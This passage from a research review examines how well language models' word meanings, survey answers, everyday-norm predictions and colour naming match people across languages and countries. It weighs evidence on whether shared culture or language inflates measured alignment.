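In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) described words by their scores on 13 dimensions rather than by their neighbours. Earlier research had linked these dimensions to brain activity. Seven concern the senses and the body (colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch and movement), and the other six are time, space, number, thinking, emotion and social life. Each dimension has a few anchor words, such as "red" and "blue" for colour, and a word's score is its average similarity to those anchors. Researchers can then compare the 13 scores for "rose" with the scores for its translation.

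They tried this and three other descriptions on the same kind of embeddings in 53 languages. Their averages use Fisher's transformation of the correlation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches the upper end of the scale. The last column shows the averages converted back to approximate ordinary correlations.

| How each word is described | Mean agreement (z) | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|
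| 13 dimensions | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Similarity to all other words on the list | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Similarity to 100 words for common features | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Similarity to its 100 nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The nearest neighbours are a hard test because all 100 are close to the word, so the correlation depends on small differences between them. Averaging over several anchors cancels out accidents such as the French in-laws. The small number of dimensions does not fully explain the result, since only about one in 200 random groupings of words into 13 dimensions did as well. Still, 0.56 is not a general measure of agreement between languages, because a broad description of meaning leaves out many of the details on which they differ. For the same reason, a model tested on broad dimensions should lose less outside English than one tested on fine distinctions between similar words.

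Fu and colleagues also collected ratings on the 13 dimensions from 253 native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, each of whom rated 207 basic words. About 66% of the variance was common to everyone, only 4% was specific to a language, and the rest came from individual differences and noise. These figures exclude 19 people whose ratings correlated below 0.5 with their own group's average, but including them gave similar results. This is good evidence that U is large for basic vocabulary, though it is an easy case, since people anywhere can agree that "red" has to do with colour and that most words have nothing to do with taste.

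### Climate as a possible cause

Fu and colleagues then looked for what predicts the remaining differences. Languages from places with similar temperatures and rainfall had more similar scores on the 13 dimensions after adjusting for culture, geography and linguistic history. In the text data, the standardized coefficient was 0.28 for climate and 0.22 for linguistic history. Neither culture nor geography had a clear effect of its own there, but culture did when the embeddings were learned partly from film and television subtitles.

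In the human ratings, the coefficient for climate was 0.53, but it is based on only 28 pairs from eight languages. Fu and colleagues propose that climate affects what people see, touch and smell, and therefore what words mean to them. But in the text data, climate also predicted differences on number and social life and not on shape, which a purely sensory explanation wouldn't suggest. Fu and colleagues argue that abstract dimensions also depend partly on sensory experience.

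The brain data are weaker still. They come from 86 people with 45 native languages who listened to passages from *Alice in Wonderland* in a scanner. In one of the 12 regions examined, the right anterior temporal lobe, activity patterns were more alike for languages whose words had more similar scores. Climate predicted the patterns there with a coefficient of 0.12. Most languages had only one or two speakers. All the participants were recruited in Boston and were proficient in English, so the climate used was that of their native language's homeland, not the one they were living in. Fu and colleagues call this part exploratory and say it needs replication.

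### Do differences in text reflect differences between people?

A shared-culture effect requires people's judgments to differ between languages, not just the texts. If one Wikipedia has many articles on football and another has many on saints, embeddings trained on them will differ even if the speakers have the same concepts. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which compares emotional meaning across languages, lists differences in the texts' genre, register, topic and time period as possible causes of its own results.

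Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, measured how much such factors matter by matching English word embeddings to those of other languages and scoring how reliably each word landed near its translation, with 1 as a perfect score. Spanish scored 0.757 and Basque 0.466, a gap of 0.291. Cutting the Spanish and Basque Wikipedias to the same size reduced the gap to 0.251, and matching their topics reduced it to 0.243. When they also removed word endings, the gap shrank to 0.129, mostly because the Spanish score fell.

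Spanish embeddings trained on only as much text as the Quechua Wikipedia contains were about as hard to match to English as Quechua embeddings were. Even two sets of English embeddings did not match perfectly when one was trained on a small enough sample of text.

So too little text is part of the reason for low agreement between languages. It would not by itself explain why similar cultures agree more, but similar topics in neighbouring countries' Wikipedias might. The TOEFL essays are a useful check because the prompts held the topic constant, although writers from different countries could still choose different examples.

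As a more direct test, Thompson and colleagues compared their embedding-based scores with people's ratings of how closely Dutch and English words correspond. The correlation was 0.33 across 201 individual word pairs but 0.60 across the averages for 15 domains. For Japanese and English, the correlation was 0.29. Embeddings are therefore a better guide to which domains vary between languages than to whether a particular word does.

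*Multi-SimLex* (2020) provides similarity ratings that don't rely on embeddings. At least ten native speakers of each of 12 languages rated the same 1,888 word pairs, translated from English, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average ratings correlated between languages at 0.63 to 0.86. Ratings agreed most between Mandarin and Cantonese, and were also similar between Russian and Polish, Finnish and Estonian, and Spanish and French. People's judgments therefore follow the relationships between their languages. English ratings correlated at 0.83 with Welsh, 0.78 with Mandarin and 0.66 with Kiswahili. These figures may make English look more typical than it is, because all the pairs started out in English.

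Some differences come from vocabulary. English speakers rated "woman" and "wife" 0.9, while Kiswahili and Welsh speakers rated them above 4. Spanish speakers rated "bank" and "seat" 5.1 because "banco" also means bench. Other differences are translation problems. Every Welsh rater gave "promise" and "swear" a 0, possibly because the Welsh word chosen for "swear" was unfamiliar.

### Where to expect the most inflation

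These ratings allow a rough estimate of C. If the average agreement between pairs of *k* raters is *r*, the expected correlation between their mean rating and that of a similar group of *k* raters is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the 13 English raters in *Multi-SimLex*, average agreement was 0.698, which gives an expected correlation of 0.97. Similar calculations give the figures in the table below. The fourth column is the shared-culture effect for a model with the same mix of U, C and noise as people, and the last column is the limit for a model with only C.

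| Human ratings | Same language | Different languages | Likely effect | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic words on 13 dimensions | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Word similarity, English and Mandarin | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Word similarity, English and Kiswahili | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

This calculation counts translation problems as C, so the word-similarity figures probably overstate the effect of culture alone, but the type of question still clearly matters. In an English-only study, there is little risk that a shared background inflates the score when the question is whether words have to do with colour or movement, but it could account for a fifth or more of the score when the question is how similar pairs of words are.

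The evidence on particular domains still comes mostly from text. Inflation should be small for number words and probably for kinship, apart from distinctions like the Indonesian one. It should be larger for values and many other abstract words. For example, "impressed" is clearly positive in English, but Thompson and colleagues point out that Italians rate "impressionato" more negatively.

Differences between languages are harder to predict for household objects. The objects' names match poorly across languages, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgments of how similar things are can differ from how they name them. Two groups may sort bottles and jars under different words and still agree about which ones look alike. A study that uses photographs of objects could therefore contain less C than one that uses their names.

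## Whose survey answers do models resemble, and is language the cause?

Words for values match poorly across languages, so a shared language background could substantially raise alignment scores on questions about values. Several studies have compared models with people from dozens of countries on such questions.

### The first comparisons

An early study, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), used World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from one of OpenAI's GPT models. They then correlated the model's average answers with each nation's average answers across the questions, which gave each nation one alignment score.

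These scores were lower for nations culturally more distant from the United States. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of that distance, the correlation was −0.70, which measures how regular the decline is, not how steep. The decline remained when Atari and colleagues adjusted for geography. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

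The scores correlated even more strongly with wealth. The correlation was 0.85 with both the logarithm of national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, including how much their people write online, so these correlations alone can't identify the cause.

Atari and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't ask for opinions. In the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT answered 20 of these triads 1,100 times. Its choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, out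 of 31 human populations. Atari and colleagues considered the training text the most likely reason but did not test this explanation.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five GPT models among 107 countries and territories on a well-known map of national values, using the ten survey questions the map is based on. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and protecting the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

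Language does not explain well which countries the models resemble. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland, where most people speak a language unrelated to English. It was 3.95 units from Ghana, where English is the official language, and only Jordan and Libya were further away. Most Ghanaians grow up speaking another language, which weakens the comparison. Still, Spanish-speaking Uruguay was also among GPT's closest matches in the earlier study. Overall, the models seem to resemble people in rich and mostly Western countries more than they resemble English speakers.

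Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Since GPT-4o matched Finns much less closely when told to answer as one, its original match probably had little to do with any accurate picture of Finns.

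### Good predictions for each country, poor ones for the differences

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested much newer models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their human data came from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario paired one of 15 kinds of behaviour with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant.

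The models had to predict the average rating in a named society. This task measures what a model has learned about other people's norms, which may differ from the answers it gives when the prompt doesn't name a society.

| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within one society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
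| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The first column shows the kind of scores that a study of a single country would report, and they look excellent. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study of American norms in which models made better estimates than most human participants. But a model can score well on this measure by learning what nearly everyone agrees on, such as that laughing is fine at a party and wrong at a funeral.

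The second column measures how well a model predicts which societies are stricter about a particular scenario. The third compares the size of the predicted differences with the real ones. Suppose the real averages for singing on a bus were −1, 0 and 1 in three societies. A model that predicted −0.4, 0 and 0.4 would have a perfect correlation but only 40% of the real spread. The actual models did badly on both measures. Noise in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations to only 0.26 to 0.40.

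In terms of the U and C model, the predictions contain a lot of U and little of each society's own C. A high score on everyday norms in one country is therefore probably not mostly due to shared culture, and it is poor evidence that the language model has captured anything particular to that country.

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did best on behaviours that people often call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind. That seems plausible, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public and rarely mention newspapers. However, the explanation is based on only 15 behaviours.

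The predictions were also more accurate for more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77. This resembles the pattern in *Which Humans?*. However, more developed societies also tended to have less unusual norms and to use more of the rating scale. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two properties, most of the relationship disappeared, and in some models all of it did.

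The models reproduced 18% to 29% of Western societies' departures from the world average and 26% to 44% of Asian societies' departures. These results provide little evidence that the models had learned Western norms in more detail than others.

The human samples were not representative. On average, 70% of the participants were students, and students in different countries may resemble each other more than their parents do. On three measures of values, though, the survey's country averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students made almost no difference to its accuracy.

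### Whose norms does a model follow by default?

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its predictions for Australia, with the United States second.

The survey data don't support the natural conclusion that the models answer like Americans. Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to a model's default ratings, and the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. Each model's default ratings were closer to its own portrayal of America than to the ratings of the Americans who took part.

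*Expressing Social Emotions* reports another case of models misrepresenting Americans. It builds on a human study that compared emotions that connect people, such as friendly feelings, with emotions that set a person apart, such as pride. European Americans expressed the emotions that set a person apart more strongly, but all six models, when told to answer as a European American, expressed the connecting emotions more strongly. The models' ratings also varied less, as if spread evenly over 2.8 of the scale's six points, compared with 4.9 for the American participants.

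A model's survey answers can therefore be closer to Americans' than to other nationalities' and still represent Americans poorly. This complicates the idea of a shared-culture effect, because the culture a model has absorbed may reflect how a country is portrayed in writing, or how a developer wants an assistant to behave.

### Does asking in another language help?

If language is the cause, asking in Chinese should make a model's answers more like those of Chinese people. Lu, Song and Zhang reported this effect in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a press release about the paper, they gave standard psychological measures in English and Chinese to ChatGPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and collected 100 answers per measure in each language. Both models' answers emphasized relationships, social harmony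 and context more in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, the models were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" than one about "your future".

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, on 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks. Prompt language had no consistent effect. It affected a few models on particular tasks, but no model on all of them. The journal declined to publish the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

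The critique is a useful warning against generalizing from two models, but it is not an exact replication. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they asked the models to give reasons for their answers. In one experiment, they also told the models in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. That could hide an effect of language, because Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones.

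*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model's origin and the prompt language. American and Chinese models did eight tasks in English and Chinese, including drawing landscapes and describing pictures, and the results were compared with 18 findings from human research. The differences between prompt languages matched the human finding in 8 cases, contradicted it in 7 and were absent in 3. The model's country of origin did no better, with 7 matches, 9 contradictions and 2 cases of no difference. In a version of the triad task, GPT-4o paired things by their relationship more often than ERNIE did, the reverse of the usual difference between Americans and East Asians.

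*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on prompt language. The researchers put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with native speakers checking the translations, and collected 332,640 answers. In the condition shown here, the prompt asked for an answer "from the perspective of a human" and named no country. The figures are average correlations between the models' and people's answers across 23 World Values Survey questions.

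| Country | Its people and answers in English | Its people and answers in its own language | Americans and answers in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
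| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The models' English answers correlate with Americans' answers at 0.82. Researchers who surveyed only Americans would report that score and might call the models human-like, even though the same answers barely correlate with those of people in India, Turkey or Egypt. This drop is far larger than those for word ratings. It is probably also larger than it would be for survey questions in general, because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn included ten moral questions on which countries differ greatly and left out questions with little variation.

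The English answers match those of Germans and the Dutch almost as well as those of Americans, so most of this shared-culture effect doesn't depend on sharing a language. People in those three countries answer these questions in similar ways.

Switching to the local language brought the models' answers closer to those of people in Egypt, Turkey, India, Iran and China. But the gain was not specific to speakers of that language. Answers in Arabic matched Indians' answers slightly better than answers in Hindi did (0.28 against 0.25), and answers in Hindi matched Chinese people's answers better than answers in Chinese did (0.42 against 0.38). Perhaps some languages just weaken the models' usual response patterns. In most of these countries, the models' answers in the local language still resembled Americans' answers much more than local people's.

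Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also checked, question by question, whether the models put countries in the right order. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.44 when they prompted the models in English to take the perspective of someone from a particular country, such as Egypt, and 0.38 when they named the country and used its language. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a country did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people differ between countries.

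The emotion study supports the same conclusion. Its main experiment used Spanish prompts for people from Mexico and Chile. When the researchers repeated it in English, all six models reproduced the human findings better. Each model gained a point for every finding it matched and lost one for every finding it reversed, and the average score rose from 2.3 to 4.7. Much of what models have learned about Latin Americans may come from English text, which would include many descriptions by outsiders.

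Newer models gain somewhat more from the local language. In a test with 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that using it raised the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the predicted differences larger. To see whether the larger differences were also more accurate, they asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using a society's own language instead of English brought the predictions closer to the survey in two of the four models, but none of the changes clearly exceeded its margin of error.

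### One questionnaire, two countries

Comparing countries that use different languages mixes the effects of language, culture and translation. Some World Values Survey translations change the question. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that "having casual sex" became sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. Part of the measured difference between Germans and Americans on this item may therefore come from the wording.

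Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia avoids this problem because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire about everyday norms, so any difference between their answers must come from something other than the wording. Eriksson and colleagues used a slope to measure how much of the surveyed difference each model predicted, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic prompts.

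No model distinguished the two countries' norms, even though the prompts named the country. Arabic-speaking countries share a written language, so a model trained on Arabic text may learn a blend of their norms. This comparison covers only one pair of countries, and Arabic is unusually widespread, but the same problem could arise for English, Spanish, French or Portuguese.

### Models made for Chinese and Arabic speakers

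If the language of the training text matters, models built for other languages should have different defaults. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad placed twelve models on the value map that Tao and colleagues used. The Chinese model Yi-6B scored 3.28 on the self-expression axis and 0.53 on the secular axis, nearly the same as the average of 3.35 and 0.50 that they took from the earlier GPT study.

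Two small models in the Qwen2.5 family, also Chinese, were far toward the secular end but still on the self-expression side. AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, had no position because it refused to answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad used the scale's midpoint for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, the closest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

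These models learned from too much English to be a strong test. A model trained only on Arabic would be a better one. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Naous and colleagues, who found that even such models lean towards Western culture when they fill in Arabic sentences with names, foods and similar items. Arabic websites also cover Western films, products and football clubs, so a model trained on a language does not necessarily learn mostly about the people who speak it.

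The ten models Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested came from developers in the United States, Europe and China, but gave remarkably similar answers. The answers were neutral on most topics and progressive on some, especially social tolerance. The cause of this pattern is therefore something that developers on all three continents share.

### How steady are the answers?

A position on a map is only informative if it stays roughly the same when the researcher asks again. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this in two ways. They asked each question ten times with identical wording, and they asked it with 30 different introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they then calculated

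noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across introductions) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 cases they could measure, or 42%. The worst case reached 5.56. Newer and larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two.

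Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the earlier study. That was the largest shift, and one of the Qwen models moved by only 0.11. Still, a paper that reports a model as "closest to Sweden" based on one prompt might have reported another country if the tone had been different.

The Western cluster may still be real. The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so it is very small when the models agree. Suppose that countries' averages on a ten-point question range from 2 to 9, and three models average 8, 8.5 and 9. The standard deviation between the models is 0.5. If one model's noise is 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 and it fails the test, although all three models are at the high end of the human range. To find out whether the cluster is real, a researcher would have to compare the noise with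 the spread between countries.

By that standard the cluster holds up fairly well. All ten models that could be placed landed in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the earlier GPT average. But half of the map is a loose definition of a cluster, and the models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the secular axis, a wider span than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. The finding that models lean towards self-expression is solid, but claims about which country a particular model resembles are often unreliable.

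### Training text, tuning or the questionnaire?

Tao and colleagues listed three possible causes of the pattern: English prompts, unbalanced training text and the developers' values. Experiments on prompt language have since weakened the case for English prompts. Asking in another language changes the models' answers, but they usually remain closer to those of people in the same few rich countries.

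Some of the results are due to the questionnaire. Nguyen and Ahmad found that one question became much less reliable when they asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. Prompts may also leave it unclear whose answer the researcher wants. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes said that it was very important, and sometimes that it was not important at all because an AI has no need for it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn excluded these ambiguous prompts but note that most earlier studies had used them.

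Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western lean more to the questionnaire than to the training text. That is hard to reconcile with the variety of questionnaires that produce the lean. It appeared with ten questions plotted on a map, with 23 questions in 11 languages, and with most of the World Values Survey. On a different survey about everyday norms, the models' default answers were also close to their picture of America. The choice of questions and prompts affects a model's exact position much more than the general direction of its lean.

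Two findings suggest that tuning affects whose answers models resemble. GPT-3 was near the global average on the secular axis, while GPT-3.5, the first of the five models that OpenAI tuned with human feedback, was far more secular. OpenAI may have changed the training text at the same time, so this is only suggestive. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's comparison, people's answers varied most between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable, but the models gave high scores almost regardless of the language or country in the prompt. Developers have good reasons to train an assistant to be tolerant, and this training also makes its answers more like those of tolerant populations.

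Tuning could also explain why the defaults fit real Americans less well than expected. An assistant trained to be warm and agreeable should overstate friendly feelings, as the models in the emotion study did. Hu and colleagues also found that answers in their emotion tests converged on the same very positive tone, which they attribute to human feedback. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite an older study in which then-recent models tuned with human feedback matched the American public less closely than the other models did. Tuning would then have lowered the alignment score with Americans while perhaps raising it with a more liberal group.

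Training text probably still explains the general lean best. Even GPT-3 was on the self-expression side. Text also explains some details that tuning does not, such as why the models' predictions are better about kissing than about newspapers, and why they do better when asked about Latin Americans in English. These details seem to depend on which topics and countries people write about and from whose point of view, which the language of the text indicates only roughly.

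The three causes are hard to separate because none of these studies compared the same model before and after tuning, or trained otherwise identical models on different languages. Until someone does, a close match between a model's answers and Western survey answers is good evidence of a shared-culture effect, but weak evidence that English itself produced the match.

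## Do models match colour naming and similarity judgments equally well across languages?

A model's opinions unsurprisingly depend on who wrote its training text. Judgments of how similar two colours or objects are seem closer to the basic workings of the mind, so researchers have used them to support stronger claims about shared representation. But most tests of these judgments used only English.

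### Similarity judgments in six senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested how much information about the perceptual world a system can recover from text. They described pairs of stimuli to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked how similar the two were. For example, they gave each colour as a hex code, which specifies amounts of red, green and blue in six characters. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers per pair.

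The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre (the tone quality of instruments). Marjieh and colleagues had collected new data from online workers for pitch and consonants, and the two halves of each sample correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. They concluded that GPT-4 was on par with people. But by the square-root rule for noise ceilings, a model could score at least 0.95 for pitch and 0.68 for consonants, so GPT-4 came close to the ceiling only for pitch.

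The match between the models' pitch ratings and people's may be partly cultural. Both rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, which Marjieh and colleagues describe as a tendency of Western listeners. When they asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it referred to octaves and harmonic relations, which are standard topics in English texts on music theory. Most of the correlation probably comes from rating tones further apart as less alike, which listeners anywhere should do. The consonants rated include the first sounds of "thigh" and "they", which many languages lack, and speakers of those languages might rate them differently. There is only one set of human ratings for each sense, so the scores can't show how well the models would match other listeners.

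### Naming colours in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues did test a second language, Russian, for colour names. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, only *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. On Prolific, 103 native English speakers and 51 native Russian speakers named 330 standard colour samples, choosing each name from a list of 15 that GPT-4 had supplied in their language. The models were prompted in English or Russian and chose from the same lists, but were given hex codes instead of colours.

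The researchers measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which ignores the names themselves and compares only how they group the colours. For every possible pair of colours, the researcher checks whether the two systems agree that the pair belongs under one name or under two. The share of pairs on which they agree is *R*. Random groupings would also agree on many pairs, so the index subtracts *E*, the agreement expected by chance for groups of the same sizes:

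adjusted Rand index = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores 0. Suppose an English speaker calls four samples blue and two green, and a Russian speaker also splits the blues into two dark and two light. Of the 15 pairs, they disagree on the four that combine a dark blue with a light blue, so *R* is 11/15, or 0.73. For groups of these sizes *E* is 0.52, which makes the index 0.44.

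| Model | English prompts and English speakers | Russian prompts and Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 scored slightly lower in Russian. It may have been worse at naming colours in Russian, but the Russian sample was also half the size of the English one, which makes people's preferred names harder to estimate reliably. In English, participants in an earlier laboratory study matched the online participants at 0.73 to 0.75, and GPT-4's score of 0.59 is about four-fifths of that. Marjieh and colleagues give no similar figure for Russian, so it is unclear in which language GPT-4 came closer to the best possible score.

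The next table shows for how many of the 330 samples each Russian name was the most common choice.

| Name | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 applied Russian's two words for blue to 51 samples, close to the 55 for people, but it divided them differently. It called 35% of its blue samples *siniy*, compared with 53% for people. It made mistakes in English too, choosing "turquoise" for 46 samples, whereas people chose it for 15.

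The experiment shows that the model's colour naming varies with the language of the prompt. It grouped the same hex codes differently in the two languages, roughly as speakers of each do. Some difference was inevitable because the Russian list included two names for blue, but the model still had to assign those names to particular samples.

Marjieh and colleagues see this as support for the idea that language can reshape perception, but learned naming conventions would explain the result equally well. Children and foreign learners pick up colour names from other speakers, and a model could pick them up from Russian web pages that list hex codes next to colour names. An English speaker who learns which colours Russians call *goluboy* may still see the sky exactly as before. Similarity ratings from both English and Russian speakers would test perception better, but the researchers compared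 the two languages only on names.

In terms of the U and C model, GPT-4 had learned an English C and a Russian C, and the prompt selected between them. Switching languages worked much better here than it did for survey answers, probably because colour words are part of the language itself. Russian writers who disagree about religion and divorce still use *goluboy* for much the same colours.

### Colour in newer models

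Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed plain coloured squares to six open models that accept images as well as text. On 111 typical samples, such as a strong red, the models gave the same name as people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 samples, which includes muted and in-between colours, they agreed with two mathematical models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

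People also find muted colours harder to name consistently. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. For the strongest shades, 74% of answers were the expected colour, compared with 25% for the weakest. The researchers pooled the results from all three languages, so the experiment can't show how their speakers differ. But they cite evidence that across more than 110 languages, the best examples of colour words cluster around the same white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. Languages differ more in where one colour ends and the next begins. A study that uses only typical colours will therefore mostly measure U, and could miss a model's errors about another language's colour boundaries.

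Gomez-Villa and colleagues also let the models name 957 colours freely in English and nine other languages, and counted the names that every model used. There were 22 in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only 6 or 7 in French, Italian and Portuguese. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which is plausible because French speakers are unlikely to have only a third as many colour names as English speakers. But the count measures agreement among the models, not how closely any of them matches French speakers, and a single model with poor French would lower it.

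A model's language background still affects how it names a colour, even when the model is shown the colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared different sizes of one model family that had the same visual component but different language components, and found that the colour vocabulary differed between sizes.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, by Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), examines models' internal states instead of their answers. The researchers gave six models colour descriptions written by people, such as "dark green", in English and nine other languages. For each layer of a model, they built a table of how similar its internal states were for every pair of colours. They compared these tables across languages and with distances in CIE-LAB, a colour coordinate system in which distance approximates how different two colours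 look. Both comparisons use centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that scores a perfect match as 1.

The average match between tables for different languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The match with CIE-LAB was much weaker. In samples of 122 English descriptions, it peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the earliest layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched CIE-LAB three to four times better than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

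Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages talk about colour more than how colours look. This matters for the confound because agreement between a model's English and Korean responses is easy to mistake for shared representation. The same network processes both languages, so some of the agreement may come from word fragments the languages share, or from English text influencing how the model handles Korean. CIE-LAB is a single standard for everyone, so this study can't show whether the model's Korean colours match those of Korean speakers. Of these studies, only the one from 2023 compared models separately with speakers of two languages.

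### Word ratings and object concepts

The evidence on concepts covers far more words but fewer languages. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with people on about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from the published Glasgow and Lancaster norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 native English speakers from the University of Glasgow community, with an average age of 22, rated words for general qualities such as pleasantness, arousal and concreteness. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 Mechanical Turk workers rated words for six senses and for actions of five body parts.

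GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on general qualities, they found no evidence that the model did worse, but this was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. They conclude that text alone conveys little of the bodily side of meaning.

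Language background could exaggerate this contrast. Speakers of eight languages largely agreed in their ratings of basic words on sensory and other dimensions, while English and Japanese speakers hardly agree on how arousing emotional experiences are. If the general qualities contain more C than the sensory ones, a shared background will raise an English-trained model's score most on the general qualities, and the gap might be smaller with Japanese raters. The gap probably wouldn't disappear, because PaLM's ratings of bodily action were almost unrelated to people's.

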